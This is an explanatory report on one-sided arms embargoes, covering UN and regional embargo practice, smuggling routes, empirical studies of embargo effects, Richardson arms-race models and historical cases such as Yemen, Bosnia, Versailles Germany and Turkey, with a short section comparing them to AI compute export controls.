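# Asymmetric arms embargoes: restricting one party and not its rival

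## What makes an arms embargo one-sided

An arms embargo is a ban on supplying weapons to a state, a territory or an armed group. Most embargoes also cover ammunition, components and spare parts, and many forbid training, technical help and the financing of arms purchases. *Arms embargoes*, the online archive of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the embargo as a sanction that can coerce states and armed groups into better behaviour. It works differently from most other sanctions. A trade ban or an asset freeze does economic damage and leaves the target to decide whether its policy is worth the damage. An arms embargo mainly restricts a party's ability to use military force, as Vorrath (2024) explains in *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny*.

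A one-sided embargo limits one party's arms much more than its rival's. The party it binds is the restricted side, and the rival that can still obtain arms is the unrestricted side. An embargo is one-sided in text when it names only one party, and one-sided in effect when it names all parties but hurts one of them far more.

### Who imposes embargoes, and how the UN runs them

The widest embargoes come from the UN Security Council, a body of 15 states that deals with threats to peace and whose five permanent members each have a veto. Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Council order measures "not involving the use of armed force", including mandatory embargoes that bind every member state. The Council can also issue a voluntary embargo, which only asks states to stop selling arms. It did so for Ethiopia and Eritrea in February 1999 and made the ban binding in May 2000. By then the two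 countries had spent about $1 billion on arms between them, according to *Sanctions Sans Commitment* by Cortright, Lopez and Gerber.

Regional bodies impose embargoes too. GRIP's database *The arms embargoes* lists the European Union, the African Union, the Arab League and the West African bloc ECOWAS alongside the UN. An EU embargo binds only EU members, so its effect depends on how much of the target's weaponry comes from them. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* counts 14 UN and 22 EU embargoes in force in 2025. A supplier state can also act alone. The United States has restricted arms sales to dozens of countries, and it kept its restrictions on Libya after the UN suspended the international ones in 1999.

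The Security Council normally sets up a sanctions committee of all 15 Council members for each UN embargo. The committee decides by consensus, so any member, permanent or not, can block a decision, though the chair can refer the matter back to the Council. The committee can add people and groups to a sanctions list and approve deliveries that fall under an exemption. A panel of experts investigates suspected breaches, tries to trace weapons to their source, and reports to the committee.

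Member states are responsible for enforcement, especially the neighbours of the embargoed territory and the large arms exporters. The Council can authorise states to search suspicious cargo and seize prohibited items, and it has extended that power to ships off Somalia and Libya. Only a minority of governments report on how they implement an embargo. Penalties are also rare. Of the 20 entries on the Somalia sanctions list at the end of 2022, Vorrath counts three that were based on a breach of the arms embargo. As a result, many prohibited arms still reach the battlefield, and one side may receive more of them than the other.

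### How an embargo comes to bind one side

The simplest case is an embargo whose text names only one party. In April 2015 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2216 on Yemen. The Houthi movement had seized the capital and was advancing on Aden against the government of President Hadi. The resolution placed an arms embargo on the Houthi leadership and its allies around the former president, Ali Abdullah Saleh. Hadi's government remained free to import weapons, and a Saudi-led coalition was already fighting on its behalf. Fourteen members voted in favour and Russia abstained. In the verbatim record of the meeting, the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2015), the British delegate declared support for the Saudi-led intervention. The Russian delegate, speaking next, complained that his country had "insisted on the necessity of a comprehensive arms embargo" and that Yemen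 was full of weapons.

Vorrath calls such embargoes asymmetric and says they amount to taking sides. According to her, the military reasoning is that a sanctioned group usually falls behind if its opponent can keep receiving arms, which improves the prospects of an outside intervention against the group.

A one-sided text does not guarantee a one-sided effect, however. In January 2023 the UN's list for the Taliban held 135 people and five entities, while the Houthi side of the Yemen list held twelve people and one entity. Yet the Houthi embargo mattered more in practice. Saudi Arabia borders Houthi territory and had a vital interest in enforcing the ban, and the US Navy intercepted boats at sea, including one carrying more than 2,000 assault rifles that same month. The Taliban embargo had no comparable neighbour to enforce it. Even the Houthis kept some access to weapons. Resolution 2216,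 reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Demands End to Yemen Violence* (2015), demanded that they give up the arms they had taken from the Yemeni state, including missile systems.

An embargo can also apply to every side and still restrict mainly one, because the other already has weapons and the factories to make them. The standard example is the embargo the Security Council placed on all of Yugoslavia in September 1991, as the country broke apart. Serb forces could draw on the Yugoslav army's arsenal, while the Bosnian government had few weapons. Prospect's *Sarajevo remembers* says the ban "preserved a gross disparity in force".

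Uneven compliance can also make an embargo one-sided, even where the two sides' stocks are less unequal. When the Security Council embargoed all of Libya in 2011, Russia understood it as a full ban, but several states then supplied the Libyan rebels, citing ambiguous wording in the resolutions. *Proposed Arms Embargo on Syria a Political Mockery* (Global Issues, 2014) reports that this experience shaped Russia's position on the Syrian war. Russia, the Assad government's main supplier, ruled out any embargo on Syria without convincing guarantees that states would stop arming the rebels. Russia had an obvious interest in taking this position, but its worry was reasonable, because even an embargo that covers both sides restricts only one if only that side's suppliers comply.

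Finally, a single supplier can stop selling to a client whose rival can still buy arms. The US Congress cut off arms to Turkey in February 1975, after Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974. Greece, Turkey's rival, could still buy from both European and American makers. No international body was involved, and no rule bound other suppliers. How much such a cut-off hurts depends on how heavily the client's forces rely on that supplier for new equipment and spare parts.

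UN arms embargoes are now usually one-sided in their wording. Hogendoorn's *The Humanitarian Impact of UN Arms Embargoes* counted 11 mandatory embargoes that the Security Council had imposed since 1990 to end or limit fighting, nine of which covered all parties. Today SIPRI lists 14 mandatory UN embargoes with no end date. Eight apply only to non-governmental forces, one to the Taliban, and one to Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Several began as bans on a whole country, and the Council later exempted the government.

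### Tierney's objection to treating all sides alike

In *Irrelevant Or Malevolent?* (2005), the political scientist Dominic Tierney distinguishes partial embargoes, which target selected groups in a civil war, from impartial embargoes, which apply to all sides. The distinction concerns the text of the rule, so an impartial embargo may still be one-sided in effect.

His general verdict on both is harsh. States rarely enforce an arms embargo in a civil war, and the UN loses credibility when they do not. The ban seldom changes what the combatants want. It also pushes the targeted society towards crime, because weapons have to come through smugglers, and rewards suppliers willing to break the rules.

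Tierney argues that enforcing an impartial embargo can make matters worse, because it shapes the course of the war in "unpredictable and immoral ways". He wants the UN to limit its use of impartial embargoes and reform partial ones instead.

Hogendoorn, who studied 125 civil conflicts since the Second World War and looked closely at four embargoed ones, sets out the military logic that makes this plausible. What an embargo does to the balance of power depends on its form and on the balance at the start:

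| Form of embargo | Balance at the start | Balance under the embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Equal | Still equal, a stalemate |
| Impartial | Unequal | Still unequal, with the advantage to the better-armed side |
| Partial | Equal | Tilts towards the unrestricted side |
| Partial | Unequal | The stronger side pulls further ahead, or the weaker side catches up or overtakes it |

The second row shows the case that troubles critics of impartial embargoes. There, the embargo blocks imports that the weaker side might have used to reduce an existing inequality, and stricter enforcement blocks more of them. The table may understate the effect in a long war, since only a side with its own arms factories can replace what it loses. Vorrath notes that when an embargo affects the parties unequally, it usually favours the militarily strongest.

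Enforcing a partial embargo furthers its sponsors' aims, which is a good reason to treat the two forms differently. Without enforcement, a partial embargo does little. The Council lifted its embargo on Rwanda's government but kept one on the Hutu rebels in eastern Zaire after 1995. It made no serious effort to police the rebel embargo, and Cortright and colleagues found that the rebels grew stronger militarily while it lasted. The case of UNITA, the rebel movement in Angola, is more encouraging. In 1999 UN investigators began to document in detail who was supplying it, and a later UN report found that its arms imports had fallen steeply. Cortright and colleagues credit this mostly to UNITA's battlefield defeats, which deprived it of diamond mines and supply routes, and only partly to the embargo. Reform of the kind Tierney favours may therefore work best against a group that is already losing.

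Partial embargoes also require someone to choose which side to restrict, a difficulty that better policing cannot remove. The table shows that restricting the weaker party widens the gap between the two sides, and the Security Council tends to restrict rebels rather than governments, whatever the merits of either.

### The case for impartial embargoes

Defenders of impartial embargoes argue that an effective embargo means fewer arms, that fewer arms mean less fighting, and that less fighting means peace or at least less destruction. Hogendoorn calls this the prevailing theory. Cortright and colleagues defend a version of it, arguing that an embargo denies weapons to people who would misuse them while sparing civilians the hardship of a general trade ban. In their view, an embargo doesn't have to stop every shipment, as long as it makes arms expensive enough to change the combatants' calculations.

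There is some evidence that enforcing an embargo can raise the price of arms. In 1998, during the conflict in Kosovo, the Security Council placed an embargo on Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro. When Yugoslav troops deployed along the border between Kosovo and Macedonia, the price of an AK-47 reportedly rose from 50 to 1,000 German marks. Serbia was itself under the embargo, but it was already well stocked with weapons. It was the only party that took steps to enforce the embargo, and it did so against the Albanian rebels. Enforcement can therefore make arms scarce almost entirely for one side.

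The claim that embargoes spare civilians is also open to doubt. *Embargoes, Weapons, and Violence*, a study of embargoes from 1989 to 2004, argues that a government weakened by an embargo may rely more on repressing civilians to hold off its domestic opponents. The effect is milder where the government can still get weapons from suppliers who ignore the ban. Because this finding concerns embargoed governments, it counts against partial embargoes that restrict the government as much as against impartial ones.

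A second defence is neutrality. An outside body that treats all parties alike can present itself as a mediator and avoid judging who deserves to win. When Paul Wolfowitz, a former US deputy defence secretary, objected in 2011 that the Libyan embargo covered the whole country, The American Conservative replied that such embargoes upset people who want to take a side. That is often true, and the Council's Western members plainly wanted to take a side in Yemen. But this defence does not answer Tierney, because a rule with equal terms can still help to decide the war. Equal terms are most useful where the sides begin roughly equal and outside suppliers respect the ban on both.

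A more practical argument concerns the safety of peacekeepers. UN troops are often few, lightly armed and stationed between the combatants. If their own governments begin to arm one side, the other side has a reason to treat the troops as enemies. According to the New York Review of Books, Western policymakers were preoccupied with the prospect of a hostage crisis once their troops had arrived in Bosnia in late 1992. After Ethiopia and Eritrea signed a peace agreement, the United States proposed an early end to the embargo on both. Canada and the Netherlands, whose soldiers were monitoring the ceasefire, were among the states that objected. This is probably the hardest of the three arguments to dismiss, but it applies only where troops are on the ground, and it is a stronger argument against changing an embargo in the middle of a mission than for an impartial one from the start.

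### From arms to compute

Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A compute embargo denies a country or a developer advanced AI chips, the means to make them, or remote use of them. The main example is the set of US rules that restrict AI chips for China. These rules are one-sided as written, and they come from a supplier state rather than the Security Council, so they are closer to the American cut-off of Turkey than to the UN's embargoes on rebel groups.

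Compute embargoes are also part of a wider trend. SIPRI reports that states increasingly act alone, or outside the established forums, to create new controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Arms embargoes have long had trouble with such goods. UN experts on Libya, for example, had to ask whether patrol boats and jamming equipment counted as arms. The difficulty is greater with AI chips, because the same chip can serve a hospital, a search engine or an army. Unlike a rifle, a chip can also be used remotely, so the restricted party can rent the use of one that never leaves another country. The rivals may be companies as well as states, since a law can restrict one AI developer and not its competitors.

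An arms embargo affects the military balance, the race to arm, and the peace terms each side will accept. The question for AI is which of these effects also occur when the restricted good is compute and the rivals are AI developers or the countries that host them.

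## How far an embargo changes the military balance

An embargo changes the military balance by changing what each side can put in the field. At the end of a year of war, a side has the weapons it started with, minus those it lost in combat or wore out, plus those it made, imported lawfully or smuggled in:

*weapons at year's end = existing stocks − losses and wear + domestic production + permitted imports + leakage*

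An embargo directly reduces the restricted side's legal arms imports, and a shortage of foreign spare parts can also make its weapons wear out sooner. The restricted side keeps its existing stocks and factories. Any embargoed goods that still reach it are called leakage.

### An equal ban on unequal sides

In a hypothetical war, Side A starts with 1,000 artillery pieces and a factory that makes 100 a year. Side B starts with 200 and has no factory. Each side loses a fifth of its artillery every year and would import 100 pieces a year if it could.

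| | A, open trade | B, open trade | Ratio | A, embargo on both | B, embargo on both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 200 | 5.0 | 1,000 | 200 | 5.0 |
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 260 | 3.8 | 900 | 160 | 5.6 |
| Year 2 | 1,000 | 308 | 3.2 | 820 | 128 | 6.4 |
| Year 3 | 1,000 | 346 | 2.9 | 756 | 102 | 7.4 |

With open trade, B gradually catches up. Under the embargo, A's lead grows from 5:1 to more than 7:1. By the end of the third year, the embargo leaves each side with 244 fewer guns than it would have had with open trade, a reduction of about a quarter for A and 70 percent for B.

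The ratio rises because A has a factory. Without it, both arsenals would shrink at the same rate and the ratio would stay at five, which is still worse for B than open trade. After three years, an embargo on B alone would produce a ratio of 9.8, and an embargo on A alone would produce a ratio of 2.2. In this war, an embargo on both sides is closer to an embargo on B alone than to no embargo.

The example leaves out ammunition and training, and it assumes that both sides lose guns at the same rate. A badly outgunned army probably loses them faster, so the effect on B could be worse. Smuggling would reduce the effect, so much depends on how hard it is. If B could smuggle in just 20 guns a year, a fifth of what it would have bought legally, the ratio would stay at five.

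### How arms get past an embargo

Liberia's government had been under a UN embargo since March 2001 because it supported rebels in Sierra Leone. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Says Liberia Illegally Importing Arms*, UN experts found that more than 200 tons of weapons still reached the country from Yugoslavia between June and August 2002. Six cargo planes brought in rifles, pistols, grenades, mines, missile launchers and ammunition. A Belgrade company supplied the weapons, many of which were older equipment from Yugoslav army stocks.

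A deal of this kind usually starts with a broker, who brings buyer and seller together and arranges payment and transport. Brokers often spread a deal over several countries and pick places where the law or its enforcement is weak.

The broker then needs an end-user certificate, in which the buying country confirms who will finally receive the arms. Exporting governments rely on this document when they approve a sale. In the Liberian case, UN News (2002) reported that the experts obtained false Nigerian certificates that a nonexistent Nigerian company and several go-between firms and brokers had used.

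Corrupt officials sell blank end-user certificates, with genuine signatures and stamps, for as little as $200, according to the Small Arms Survey's *Who's Buying?* (2008). The trafficker fills in the date, the supplier and the goods, and often nobody checks whether the document is authentic, partly because of the workload. A commentator told RFE/RL in 2002 that exporting countries may have hundreds or thousands of authorisations to handle each year, and that the number of private brokers was growing. The UN panel on Liberia recommended a standard certificate that would show the actual recipient.

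Traffickers must then move the goods. The flight authorisations and cargo manifests for the Liberian shipments listed Nigeria as the destination. Separate flight requests for the same aircraft listed Liberia and described the cargo as drilling equipment for a diamond mine. Each set looked plausible on its own, so only someone who compared them would have found the fraud.

Traffickers often name a neighbour of the embargoed country as the buyer, because the last stage of the journey is then a short trip across a border. In an earlier set of Liberian purchases, most of the false certificates named Guinea, which borders Liberia. A neighbouring government may also let the arms through because it wants one side to win.

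Traffickers can do without forged documents when corrupt officials help them. The Small Arms Survey's *Deadly Deception* describes a cargo flight from Jordan to Peru in March 1999 that dropped hundreds of assault rifles by parachute over southern Colombia. The rifles were supposedly for the Peruvian military, but high-ranking Peruvian officials had diverted them to the FARC, a Colombian rebel group. If an exporter had called the Peruvian authorities to check the sale, the officials involved in the fraud might have answered.

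Everyone in a smuggling chain takes a share, so the buyer pays more per weapon. If smuggling triples the price of a rifle, a side with a fixed budget gets a third as many, even if every shipment arrives. The mark-up does less harm to a side with plenty of money.

### Why light weapons leak more easily than heavy ones

The Liberian flights carried an average of about 33 tons each, enough for several thousand rifles but less than the weight of most battle tanks. Rifles also require little training or maintenance, and an army can hide them in any building. Tanks and aircraft need trained crews, workshops and a steady supply of parts. They are visible from the air, and few countries make them, so investigators have a better chance of tracing their sale.

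Cole (2001), in *Procurement*, summarises a UN investigation of Liberia's earlier purchases that fits this pattern. Several shipments of small arms, ammunition and helicopter spare parts from Kyrgyzstan and Uganda got through, but two shipments of attack helicopters did not, because the UN detected them. The UN also stopped a very large ammunition shipment from Uganda, which suggests that bulk attracts attention as well. Two failed helicopter deals are little evidence for a general rule, but there are strong practical reasons to expect one.

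An embargo can leave two sides with similar infantry but very different numbers of tanks, guns and aircraft, as it broadly did in Bosnia. In the hypothetical war, B might replace all its rifles through smugglers and still fail to get its 20 artillery pieces a year.

The limits on heavy weapons matter much less when the supplier is a government willing to break the embargo openly, because it has its own ships and aircraft and does not need a forged certificate. *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (Bove and Böhmelt, 2021) cites one such case from the UN embargo on Yugoslavia, when Russia and the United Kingdom both supplied missiles and combat aircraft engines to the embargoed forces.

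### What happens to recorded imports

*Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes* (Brzoska 2008) analysed 74 embargo cases between 1990 and 2005. In about 30 percent of them, the embargo notably affected the target's pattern of arms imports. Embargoes had much less effect on the policies they were meant to change, though this effect grew the longer they lasted. SIPRI has reported similarly modest effects for UN embargoes since 1990. Brzoska also examined whether the governments behind an embargo were satisfied with it. An embargo is a small burden on these governments, so they may count even a partly enforced one as a success, which helps to explain why they keep imposing them.

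The 30 percent figure concerns the target's imports, so it cannot show how the military balance changed. In the invented war, the embargo on both sides stopped A's imports completely, but A's lead still grew. An embargo that counts as a success by the import measure could have strengthened either side, depending on what the target already had and what its rival could obtain.

Research on small arms finds a clearer fall in trade. *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons* (Baronchelli, Caruso and Ricciuti, 2022) examines exports between 9,275 pairs of countries from 1990 to 2017. It uses a gravity model, which estimates normal trade between two countries from their wealth and other characteristics, to measure how exports changed when the importer came under an embargo. Exports to embargoed countries fell by 33 percent. EU embargoes reduced them by 37 percent, while UN embargoes had no statistically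 significant effect. These figures come from customs data, so they cover only the trade that governments declare. Shipments sent under a false destination are either missing from the data or recorded as sales to the wrong country.

Bove and Böhmelt tried to detect this kind of diversion indirectly. If smugglers send arms through neighbouring countries, those countries should import more arms once an embargo begins. But countries next to a war may buy arms anyway, out of fear that the fighting will spread. To allow for this, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in arms imports over time in countries that bordered an embargoed state at war with the change in countries that bordered a state at war without an embargo.

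Bove and Böhmelt's data cover imports of major weapons, such as aircraft, armoured vehicles and artillery, by 164 countries from 1960 to 2018. In 753 of 3,287 yearly observations, a country bordered at least one embargoed state at war. In those years, the country's arms imports were more than 70 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Bove and Böhmelt also followed individual exporters and found that each tended to sell less to the embargoed state and more to its neighbours.

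The pattern fits diversion but does not prove it. Bove and Böhmelt could not observe weapons crossing borders, and they do not know what share of the extra imports did. Neighbours might instead have imported more because they saw an embargoed state as a greater danger than other states at war. A test found that these neighbours were no more likely to end up in a war between states, which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it. Exporters with unsold weapons might also have looked for new customers nearby.

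Baronchelli and colleagues looked for the same neighbour effect in small arms and did not find it. This casts doubt on the view that light weapons leak most easily, since the effect should then be strongest for rifles. They also found no rise in exports of sporting guns to embargoed countries, which would have suggested that sellers were relabelling military weapons. Bove and Böhmelt, however, say that their own result holds when they use data on small-arms deals instead.

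The two studies use different comparison groups as well as different data. Baronchelli and colleagues counted all neighbours under embargo, whether or not they were at war. A neighbour can also pass on old rifles from its own armouries without importing new ones, and no trade record would show it. For light weapons, UN investigations of particular shipments are probably better evidence than either set of trade statistics, although they cover only the shipments that investigators happened to find.

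### Which companies and governments break embargoes

Trade records contain little evidence of who profits from violations, so *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2009) uses share prices instead. When fighting in an embargoed country gets worse, a company selling arms there illegally can expect more orders, while a company that obeys the embargo gains nothing and loses if the fighting delays the return of legal sales. If investors know which companies are violating the embargo, news of worse fighting should raise those companies' share prices and lower those of companies that comply.

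The researchers studied how the share prices of 153 listed arms makers responded to 18 sudden events, such as attacks and ceasefires, in eight countries under UN embargo between 1990 and 2005. They measured each company's share price movement over three days relative to its national stock market. They had no direct information on which companies were breaking the law, so they grouped the companies by the level of corruption in their home country, reasoning that companies risk less by violating an embargo where corruption is high.

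When a conflict worsened during an embargo, shares of arms companies in low-corruption countries fell by about 0.4 percent, while those in high-corruption countries rose by about 0.7 percent. The high-corruption group rose in 13 of the 18 events. Outside embargo periods, the two groups reacted alike, which makes it hard to explain the result by a general rise in demand for arms or by differences in what the two groups produce. The losses in low-corruption countries suggest that the embargoes did close a market to law-abiding suppliers.

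Share prices can reveal company involvement that customs officers have not recorded, but only as an average across many companies. The method depends on investors being well informed, and it cannot distinguish a direct sale from a sale to an intermediary who then breaks the embargo. It also misses much of the second-hand trade. The arms that reached Liberia in 2002 came largely from old army stocks, so their sale may not have affected any manufacturer's share price. UN reports on violations mostly name brokers and other intermediaries, and none of the reports names a listed company from the sample.

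DellaVigna and La Ferrara's profit estimates are less secure than their main result. They estimate that the typical company gains $1 million to $3 million a year from trade under embargo. They had no measurement of how much a typical event raises the demand for arms, so they had to assume a value. Scaled up to the whole industry, the estimate implies hundreds of millions of dollars a year for a single conflict. This looks high, because *Friends and Neighbors in the Arms Trade* (Predictive Heuristics, 2014) puts the entire illicit arms trade at roughly $1 billion a year.

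Governments break embargoes too, and their motives seem to differ from those of companies. In *Arming the Embargoed*, Moore (2010) examined pairs of suppliers and recipients to see what predicts whether a state will violate an embargo, and on what scale. The best predictors were dependence on arms imports and the similarity of the two states' alliances. Moore concludes that political interests matter more than economic ones, and reports that exporting states have violated nearly every international arms embargo. Most states could still have obeyed most of the time, since a single supplier is enough for a violation.

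Moore's data come from open sources on official transfers between states, so they can capture a government openly arming an ally but not deals that pass through brokers and false papers. The open violations may matter more for the military balance, because governments can deliver the heavy weapons that smugglers struggle to move. Governments also choose which side to arm, so their violations can make an embargo on both sides one-sided in effect, as in Libya.

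### What decides the size of the change

A long border is useful to the restricted side only if the country across it is willing to help. Bove and Böhmelt found that neighbours' arms imports rose only where their relations with the embargoed state were not hostile. The rise was also smaller for neighbours with a high international standing, which have more to lose if they are caught helping.

Access to spare parts determines how long an initial advantage in heavy weapons lasts. Suppose that A's guns in the invented war depend on foreign parts, and that without them A loses 40 percent of its guns a year instead of 20. After three years A has 412 guns instead of 756. If B's simpler weapons are unaffected, A's lead falls to about four to one, which is smaller than at the start. A ban that stops spare parts can thus weaken the better-armed side most, especially if it relies on imported aircraft.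 But parts are much easier to smuggle than whole machines. Liberia got its helicopter parts but failed to get the helicopters. Smuggled parts help only a side that already owns heavy weapons.

Compliance by major suppliers probably matters most, because it affects new weapons, ammunition and parts at the same time. Brzoska found that multilateral embargoes worked better than those of a single state, especially when more countries took part and seriously tried to implement them. Small-arms exports did not clearly fall under UN embargoes, however, which suggests that wide membership is not enough. Baronchelli and colleagues had expected EU embargoes to do better, because a small group of similar countries with a common trade policy can more easily reach agreements and carry them out.

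An embargo's effect on the restricted side depends on whether the countries that used to arm it stop doing so and whether anyone else is willing to replace them.

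## What a one-sided embargo does to an arms race

An arms race is a lasting rivalry in which two hostile powers compete to build up their forces. When an embargo limits one of them, the other may feel safer and buy less, or see a chance to pull ahead and buy more. The restricted side has a strong reason to find other suppliers or build its own factories, and if it succeeds, the race can start again.

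### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also worked on the mathematics of weather, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains the pair of equations that became the standard model of an arms race between two countries, A and B:

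*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

*dy/dt = lx − by + h*

Here x is A's level of arms, y is B's, and dx/dt is the rate at which A's level changes. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, with k measuring its strength. The term −ax, which Richardson called fatigue, represents how the burden of A's own arms slows its build-up. The constant g, the grievance, is A's hostility towards B that does not depend on how many arms either side has. In the second equation, l, b and h are B's equivalents of k, a and g.

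Suppose k and l are 1, a and b are 2, and g and h are 10. The race levels off when each side has 10 units. At that point B's arms and A's grievance each push A's level up by 10, while the burden of A's own arms pulls it down by 20.

An arms race levels off only if ab is greater than kl, according to Faria and Martynyuk (2026) in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*. This means that the two sides' self-restraint must outweigh their fear of each other. In the example, ab is 4 and kl is 1. If kl were larger than ab, both arsenals would grow without limit. Slow reactions can also destabilize a race that would otherwise level off, because each government responds to out-of-date information and overshoots. By Faria and Martynyuk's formula, the race in the example can tolerate a delay of up to about half a unit of time.

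### Capping one side

Now suppose an embargo holds B's arms at 4. A's equation becomes 0 = 4 − 2x + 10, so A settles at 7. Total arms fall from 20 to 11, but the ratio between the two sides shifts from 1:1 to 1.75:1 in A's favor.

A cap on one side can stop a runaway arms race. If k and l were 3 instead of 1, both sides would keep arming indefinitely without a cap. With B capped at 4, A would settle at 11, because B could no longer respond to A's increases by arming further.

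These results assume that A arms out of fear. A might instead be an opportunist that arms more when B is weak, because it then has a better chance of winning. A negative k can represent this, but it extends the model, which Faria and Martynyuk and most others use with a positive k. With k at −0.5 and everything else unchanged, A settles at 3.3 and B at 6.7 without an embargo. When the embargo caps B at 4, A increases its arms to 4.

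A may also arm for reasons that have little to do with B. Smith cites the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who argued that a country's arms policy follows its own internal imperatives, and that it is highly doubtful that countries arm in reaction to each other. In that case k is zero, and A has 5 units whatever happens to B.

| Why A arms | k | A and B, no embargo | A and B, with B capped at 4 | Total arms |
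|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of B | 1 | 10 and 10 | 7 and 4 | 20 → 11 |
| Domestic reasons | 0 | 5 and 7.5 | 5 and 4 | 12.5 → 9 |
| Opportunity | −0.5 | 3.3 and 6.7 | 4 and 4 | 10 → 8 |

For each unit of arms that the embargo takes from B, the level of A, the unrestricted side, changes by k/a units. If A arms out of fear, it gives up half a unit, so the embargo reduces arms on both sides. If A arms opportunistically, it adds a quarter of a unit, which offsets part of the reduction.

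An embargo may also increase B's grievance, h, if B resents its treatment. This makes no difference as long as the cap holds. But if h rises from 10 to 16 and the embargo then collapses, A settles at 12 and B at 14. The total is 26, compared with 20 if there had never been an embargo.

The model is more useful for organising these possibilities than for predicting which will occur. Richardson described the equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith reports that most surveys find only limited statistical evidence for stable equations of this type. One difficulty is that two countries' military spending can rise together because each has a powerful arms industry, or because both fear a third country. A government considering an embargo will usually have to guess the sign of k from what it knows of the rival's aims.

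### Fewer arms and less deterrence

A fall in total arms can leave one side unable to deter the other. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator studied this problem with a model of a missile war. *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) sets out the basic version, in which each side chooses whether to fire at the enemy's missiles or its cities. A missile aimed at missiles destroys f of them, and one aimed at a city causes v casualties.

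A simplified calculation shows what this implies for deterrence. If A attacks first and fires all its x missiles at B's, then B has y − fx missiles left with which to retaliate. B deters A if those missiles can cause at least C casualties, the number that A is unwilling to suffer:

*y ≥ fx + C/v*

B therefore needs more missiles when A has more. Suppose that each missile destroys half an enemy missile on average, and that B needs two surviving missiles to deter A. When both sides have 10, five of B's survive a first strike and deterrence holds. Under the embargo, A has 7 and B has 4. A first strike by A would leave B with half a missile on average, so B no longer deters A, although A still deters B. Two sides with 4 each would still deter each other, so the problem is the imbalance, not the total number of missiles.

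Intriligator and Brito (1984) concluded in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* that either an arms race or a disarming race can lead to war or to peace, depending on the weapons each side has at the start and at the end. A one-sided embargo may therefore make both sides safer if it restricts the stronger one. In the opportunist example, B starts with 6.7 missiles, enough to destroy all 3.3 of A's in a first strike. The cap reduces B to 4, A rises to 4, and each side can deter the other.

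These conclusions depend on how the modeller sets up the war. Thomas Mayer changed the conditions for attack and deterrence and in some cases got different results. Intriligator and Brito (1986), in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, replied that the results of a theoretical model depend entirely on its assumptions. Their 1974 paper, for example, allows for the time a missile takes to arrive, during which a country that detects the launch can fire before it loses its missiles. Under that assumption, B might deter A with fewer missiles.

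The model also fits nuclear missiles much better than tanks or rifles. An army that cannot retaliate against cities may still deter an attack by threatening the invader with heavy losses. The political scientist Fearon's model of arming covers rivals more generally. In it, two equal states either arm until neither could gain by suddenly building more and attacking, or they fight at the outset because arming that heavily is too expensive. A one-sided embargo makes the states' capacity to build arms unequal, and when states differ enough in this or other ways, the race may end in either war or peace.

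### How the restricted side replaces what it has lost

Substitution means making the embargoed goods at home, buying them from other suppliers or using other kinds of weapon. In Richardson's model, it raises the cap on B's arms. If new factories and suppliers lift B's arms from 4 to 8, a fearful A goes from 7 back up to 9, and most of the reduction disappears.

Replacing embargoed weapons takes time. Another government may be able to deliver surplus aircraft within months, but the buyer's crews have to learn to use them, and the new supplier's parts may not fit the old fleet. Making weapons at home requires a factory with machine tools, engineers and a steady flow of orders. The embargoed government may also substitute a weapon it can get, such as a missile, for one it cannot, such as an aircraft, but it then needs time to fit the new weapon into its forces. The embargo affects the arms race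 most while these efforts are under way.

### Germany under the Versailles limits

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles went further than an ordinary arms embargo. It limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. It also barred Germany from importing weapons and restricted what German factories could make, with Allied inspectors to check. The victors accepted no comparable limits, though the treaty presented German disarmament as a step towards a general limitation of arms.

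Because German companies could not openly make the banned weapons at home, the armed forces did much of the work abroad. In 1922 German shipyards set up a design office in The Hague that kept their submarine designers employed. Under secret agreements with the Soviet Union, the German army ran a flying school at Lipetsk from 1925 and a tank school near Kazan from 1929. By the time both schools closed in 1933, they had trained men and tested prototypes but had produced nothing close to a fighting force. The Versailles limits thus kept Germany militarily weak for more than a decade, even though the inspectors left in 1927.

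France responded partly as a fearful rival should, shortening military service during the 1920s, to one year under a 1928 law. But it kept an army far larger than Germany's, and soon afterwards began building the Maginot Line along the border. French governments worried about what Germany, with its much larger population and more industry, could do once the limits ended. Richardson's equation cannot represent this fear, because it includes only the rival's present arms.

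The dispute over equal treatment reached a crisis at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. Germany demanded equality of rights, meaning that the other powers should disarm to its level or allow it to arm to theirs. France wanted guarantees of its security first. Germany withdrew from the talks that summer. It returned after Britain, France, Italy and the United States agreed in principle in December to grant it equality within a system that would provide security for all.

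Hitler became chancellor seven weeks later. In October 1933 Germany left the conference and the League of Nations, rejecting a plan that would have made it wait several years to rearm. In April 1934 France refused to negotiate an agreement to legalise German rearmament, and by the summer the conference had effectively failed. In March 1935 Hitler announced conscription and a peacetime army of 36 divisions.

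By then, the hidden work had shortened the delay. Germany commissioned its first new submarine in June 1935, eleven days after signing a naval agreement in which Britain accepted a larger German fleet. Its design was based on a submarine developed by the office in The Hague and built in Finland.

The one-sided limits gave German governments a grievance that their opponents found hard to answer, because the treaty had referred to general disarmament. This grievance resembles the rise in h in the worked example. But Hitler wanted far more than equality, so the grievance cannot explain the scale of German rearmament after 1933. It probably did more to weaken the other powers' willingness to enforce the limits.

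### Turkey under the US embargo

About 80 to 90 percent of the equipment Turkey used in Cyprus had come from the United States, according to Durmaz (2014) in *The U.S. Arms Embargo of 1975–1978*. Within months after the embargo began in February 1975, a lack of spare parts had grounded half of Turkey's military aircraft, and only six of its 16 Phantom fighters could fly. Turkey even asked Libya for aircraft tyres, according to *Turkey's test on technology* in Hürriyet Daily News.

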